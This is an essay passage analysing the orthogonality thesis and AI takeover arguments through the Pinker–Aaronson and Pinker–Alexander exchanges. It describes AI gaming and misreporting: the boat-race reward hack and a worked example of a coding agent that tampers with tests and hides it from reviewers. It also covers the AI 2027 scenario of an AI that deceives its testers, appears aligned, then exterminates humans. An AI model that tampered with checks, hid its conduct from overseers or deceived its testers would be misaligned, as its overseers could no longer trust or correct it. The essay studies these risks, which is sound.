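Critics of the takeover argument have made a similar accusation against its proponents. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both the orthogonality thesis and the argument's other premise, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. But they think the first premise is about instrumental intelligence and the second is about general intelligence, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

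Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier finds good ways to follow orders, while the general keeps rethinking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A program that only plays Go is like the soldier. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the board and notice, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can do that couldn't also notice that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think the risk argument draws an arbitrary line between the thoughts such a machine could and couldn't have.

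Häggström answers that a superintelligent machine could have all these thoughts without believing them, because more intelligence doesn't make anyone more likely to believe a falsehood, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If a machine judges everything by how many Go games it wins, and killing all humans doesn't affect the games, then the claim that killing them is bad is false by its standard. The machine could understand that the killing would break the Ten Commandments and not care. So Häggström thinks that skill at finding means is the only kind of intelligence either premise needs.

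Häggström allows for one exception, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them makes the agent act on them. He is skeptical of this but doesn't rule it out. Even then humans might not be safe, because objective morality might not favor our survival. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically.

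Häggström has the stronger argument. Noticing the off switch is still a way of working out how to win, but deciding that winning doesn't matter requires some other standard to judge it by. Müller and Cannon are right that humans revise their goals, but humans have many conflicting goals and can use some to criticize others. Müller and Cannon also concede that a highly capable AI with purely instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly.

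Deutsch, like Müller and Cannon, expects a truly general intelligence to be able to change its goals, but he finds this less comforting than they do. He thinks such a machine would be a person, that forcing it to work for us would be slavery, and that the most plausible AI disaster is a slave revolt. Pinker, citing Hume, replied that a computer wouldn't care whether it was a slave unless someone had made it care. Deutsch said that a creative system can't be obedient, because it will eventually get stuck if it can't change its values. Pinker accepted that such a system might need unlimited freedom to acquire knowledge, but asked why it would need the same freedom to change its goals. In this exchange Pinker consistently keeps goals and intelligence separate, and Deutsch never quite explains why a machine would have to stop wanting to solve a problem about energy in order to solve it.

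### Gadgets and a faster Einstein

In June 2022 Pinker used the separation of goals and intelligence to argue that superintelligence will never exist. He and Aaronson were debating whether larger language models would lead to general intelligence, in essays collected in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker pointed out that a basketball strategy can be intelligent if you want to win and stupid if you want to lose, or smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules. He reasoned that because goals have to come from outside a system, and no system knows all the laws of its world, "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". He concluded that there would be no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

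The part about goals doesn't follow. If goals come from outside, one system may be able to serve many of them. For example, the player who best understands how to win a game could probably also lose it most convincingly. The part about environments is stronger, because no machine will be good at everything everywhere, but this doesn't mean we need a separate machine for each job.

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, and instead gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. In principle, it could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. If it started with what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If there were also similar versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, the original humans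 would soon have little intellectual work left except to understand and carry out the machines' ideas.

Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". He pointed out that Einstein's prescription for avoiding self-destruction was a world government, and said we wouldn't call a machine superintelligent for giving that advice in seconds. Pinker also argued that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching through them a thousand times faster would hardly help, and that scientists would still have to wait for particle accelerators and clinical trials. Aaronson thought the point about searching didn't apply to his example, since a copy of Einstein would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts. He had mentioned the wait for experiments himself, but he didn't think it stopped the machines in his example from being superintelligent.

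The debate continued in July. The writer Sarah Constantin had noticed that Pinker defends the concept of g, the general factor behind people's scores on different intelligence tests, and asked why something like it couldn't extend beyond the human range. According to Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker answered that g only measures differences between people. He likened it to an overall rating for cars, which doesn't explain how engines work. He also compared "superintelligence" to Superman's "superpower", which anyone can define but nobody will ever encounter. Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century skeptic could have said the same about a single device that could let people talk to friends, play music and do difficult calculations.

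Pinker returned to these themes in 2023 in emails with the political writer Richard Hanania, who had suggested that arguments about g might have led people to imagine intelligence as a single scale across species and machines. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes a harsher passage, in which Pinker complains that people build long chains of dubious assumptions until the deduction "exponentiates our ignorance". He has a point, since five independent steps that each have a 50% chance of being right have only a 3% chance of all being right. But Pinker also accepts that goals and intelligence are separate, so that step isn't one of the dubious ones.

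### What AI had proved by late 2026

Aaronson had predicted that we would know much more by the end of the decade, including whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs. By late 2026 they clearly could. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Aaronson reported the proof that month in *The Mathocalypse*. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson had made with Andris Ambainis, and Aaronson announced the result that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, appeared the same month.

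Some of Pinker's claims about what AI can do now look wrong. In 2020 he said that a learning system would need about 60 million similar problems with correct answers to solve a hard new one, and in 2022 he said much the same about physics. But nobody could have trained a model on millions of solved versions of the Unique Games Conjecture. Russell also underestimated deep learning. In 2020 he said he smiled when people expected to surpass human intelligence by making these systems a thousand times larger.

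The 2018 book's view of intelligence as a collection of special-purpose tools has also been a poor guide to how engineers would build AI. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave a single model about 4,000 mathematical problems, mostly with one prompt each. In 2022 Pinker observed that nobody was using OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer their email, and he blamed its inability to represent intentions. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) that OpenAI was selling agents that send email and make purchases for their users.

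Pinker's argument about experiments has held up better. It matters least in mathematics, because a proof doesn't require experiments. A new cancer drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years no matter how quickly a machine designs the drug.

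## The exchange between Pinker and Scott Alexander in 2026

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), published in the magazine *Quillette*. He thinks formal debates reward zingers rather than truth, so he put his arguments in writing instead. Alexander answered on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Pinker replied at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

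Pinker and Alexander agree on more than their tone suggests. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) observes that both think AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and that neither wants to ban it. Alexander, though, sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if alignment research falls short. They disagree mainly about extinction. Pinker still calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", including the paper clip machine. He reports that Alexander has put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

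One of Alexander's complaints was that Pinker had told the public that people fear AI only because they are male. Pinker answered that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. But his remarks in 2014 and 2015 about "alpha-male psychology" were about why people believe in an AI takeover. Even if he was right about that, it wouldn't show whether they are mistaken, because a machine's goals depend on how people build it.

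### Intelligence as a quantity

The first of the four arguments in Pinker's letter is about intelligence rather than goals. In the passage Alexander quotes, Pinker says doom scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through dull and smart humans to an all-knowing superintelligence. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

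If Pinker is right, Bostrom's graph of intelligence against goals needs revising, because intelligence isn't a single quantity. But the orthogonality thesis can be restated without the graph, as the claim that any set of abilities could serve more or less any goal. A system that is good at planning, programming and persuasion could use those skills for its makers or against them, even if it were bad at chemistry. Whether it could take over would depend on whether it had the specific abilities a takeover requires.

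Alexander says his argument doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6. He argues that at some point the models will become more intelligent than humans. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but he knows of no compelling reason why it should do so just before AI reaches the human level.

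Alexander also reviews Pinker's record on AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then another. In the 2022 debate, Alexander predicted that larger models would get such questions right, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 answered them correctly. In 2023 Pinker observed that AI systems couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". By the time Alexander wrote his letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

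This is a good reason to distrust Pinker's predictions about what the next model won't be able to do, but not to doubt that intelligence and goals are separate, since that claim doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. If anything, his mistakes make the claim more important, because a machine's goals matter more when it is more capable.

Alexander then addresses Pinker's refusal to extend g, the factor from human intelligence tests, to machines. He replies that psychologists have found something like it in rats, and that comparisons between species point to a general factor across animals too. Some of this evidence is weaker than he suggests. One study he cites, a 2014 comparison of 36 species by Evan MacLean and colleagues, used two tasks to test self-control, which is much narrower than general intelligence.

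Alexander's evidence about AI is more relevant. Across generations of models, the ones that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in these skills. This may be only because newer models are larger and learn from more data, which improves all their abilities together. But his argument requires only that the improvement continue.

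It doesn't answer the other half of Pinker's argument, about experiments. In *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's views, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out how quickly AI can pass the human level. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. But a Go program can practice by playing against itself, and a machine couldn't learn how a new virus spreads, or how a government would react to an attack, that way.

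### Goals that nobody chose

If training can give a model skills its developers weren't aiming for, perhaps it can also give the model goals they didn't intend. According to Robbins, Alexander believes that a machine can have such goals. The analogy with skills is only suggestive, because an unexpected ability to write sonnets doesn't conflict with anything the developers wanted. The way training works provides a more direct argument for unintended goals.

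Pinker expects engineers to give a machine its goals, as they give a car brakes. But developers don't write goals into a modern AI model. They choose tasks and a way to score the results, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to raise its scores. This strengthens whatever behavior scored well, including behavior the developers never thought of. So a model's goals can come from outside its intelligence, as Pinker says, without anyone having chosen them.

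In Pinker's own account of human nature, for example, natural selection gave people goals, including the wish to dominate rivals, without any intention behind it. AI training is less haphazard because developers decide what to reward and can start again if they dislike the result. That makes it closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild. Breeders mostly get the dogs they want, but sometimes the dogs also have unwanted traits, such as bad hips.

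Training can go wrong through reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an early case at OpenAI in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). A program learned to play a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. Its developers rewarded it for points, assuming this would make it race. Instead it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, while its boat crashed and caught fire. It never finished the race, but it scored higher than human players.

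Greater intelligence can make a system cheat less or more, depending on how well reviewers detect the cheating. Suppose a coding agent scores 1 if its program passes an automatic test and 0 if it fails. Honest work passes 70% of the time, so it averages 0.70. Tampering with the test always produces a pass, but a reviewer notices 20% of the time and gives a score of 0, so tampering averages 0.80 and training favors it. If the agent becomes a better programmer and its honest work passes 90% of the time, honest work scores higher. But if the agent also becomes better at hiding what it does, so that the reviewer notices only 5% of the time, tampering averages 0.95 and training favors it again.

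Cheating of this kind counts against Pinker's expectation that a machine will have the goals its designers choose, but it isn't evidence that the machine wants power. The boat program didn't try to stop anyone from switching it off, and the coding agent has no use for anything beyond a passed test. The agent may have only a habit that training rewarded, rather than a goal in any interesting sense. To infer a takeover from this cheating, we would also have to assume that the system cares about scores outside its training, plans far ahead, and would score higher by controlling people.

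Pinker can also reasonably reply that engineers find and fix this kind of cheating. OpenAI's researchers, for example, could easily see that the boat was on fire. The reply is weaker when the fault is hard to see, as in the coding example, where any tampering the reviewer misses goes uncorrected.

In Ayn Rand's voice, Robbins grants that a machine might have goals its builders didn't intend, but objects that a machine "wants nothing" and "was built to please". The first claim may be true if wanting requires feelings. Pinker and Alexander disagree about whether machines could have feelings. Pinker calls concern for their suffering "depraved", while Alexander compares the skeptics to surgeons who once operated on infants without anesthesia. But takeover risk doesn't depend on who is right. A chess program steers toward checkmate and is equally hard to beat whether or not it feels anything.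 Building a machine to please people doesn't make it safe either, because people are often pleased by work that only looks good.

### The scenario in *AI 2027*

Pinker begins his November essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario coauthored by Alexander and published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved". Most diseases are cured and poverty ends. The AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and in mid-2030 it decides that the remaining humans are "too much of an impediment". It kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

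This scenario sounds far-fetched, but it is a harder test for Pinker than the paper clip machine because it avoids most of what he objected to in 2018. The AI's goals emerge from training and differ from the ones its developers wrote down. Nobody gives it one silly goal and forgets about everything else. It understands what people want well enough to seem trustworthy, and it doesn't take their instructions too literally. It kills people because they are in its way, not because it enjoys dominating them.

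The scenario also suggests why Pinker's advice to test a system thoroughly might not be enough, since a machine that behaves well whenever it is watched will pass the tests. But for this to happen, the machine must have long-term goals, realize that its developers would change them if they knew, and hide them without slipping up. The scenario describes how all this could happen, but showing that it is likely takes evidence about real systems.

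Pinker also returns to a defense he used in 2019. According to Robbins, he regards AI's dependence on human-produced chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over the power to the machines. Pinker and Alexander could both be right, at different times. As long as machines need people to run the power plants and chip factories, even an AI with terrible goals has good reason to keep those people alive, and to appear friendly until it no longer needs them. In *AI 2027*, the killing starts only after the factories are built. So Pinker's insurance lasts only while people control what the machines depend on, and companies that can save money by automating a factory will be tempted to give up some of that control.

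The AI's motive in this story is an example of instrumental convergence, a theory that Arepo (2026), who was not part of the exchange, also criticized in October in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*. Arepo argues that people have defined the theory so vaguely that it may never have made any real predictions about the world, and that even the best interpretation Arepo can find is a poor guide to how AI systems behave. Arepo, who also wrote the post on the "2.5 orthogonality theses", doesn't claim to be an expert and calls the new post a work in progress.

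The charge of vagueness is partly justified, because the theory doesn't predict how much money or computing power a given machine will try to get, or how hard it will resist being switched off. This should make us less confident that almost any goal would lead to a takeover. But it doesn't rule out the scenario in *AI 2027*, which requires only one powerful system that treats people as an obstacle.

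Pinker calls estimates like Alexander's "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins quotes with approval. Nobody can calculate these odds from data, but the estimates still show how little the orthogonality thesis settles about the risk of extinction, because people who accept it disagree so widely. Pinker thinks extinction scenarios are mostly absurd, Alexander gives humanity better than even odds of surviving, and Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

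They reach that conclusion by claiming that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very likely act in pursuit of goals, that these will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such a machine would be lethally dangerous. The orthogonality thesis is only that the third claim could be true. If the four claims were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 81%. At 71% each, it would be about 25%, which is within Alexander's range, and at 50% each it would be only 6%. People can therefore arrive at very different estimates without disagreeing strongly about any single claim, although Pinker and MIRI do disagree strongly about whether developers will get the goals wrong.
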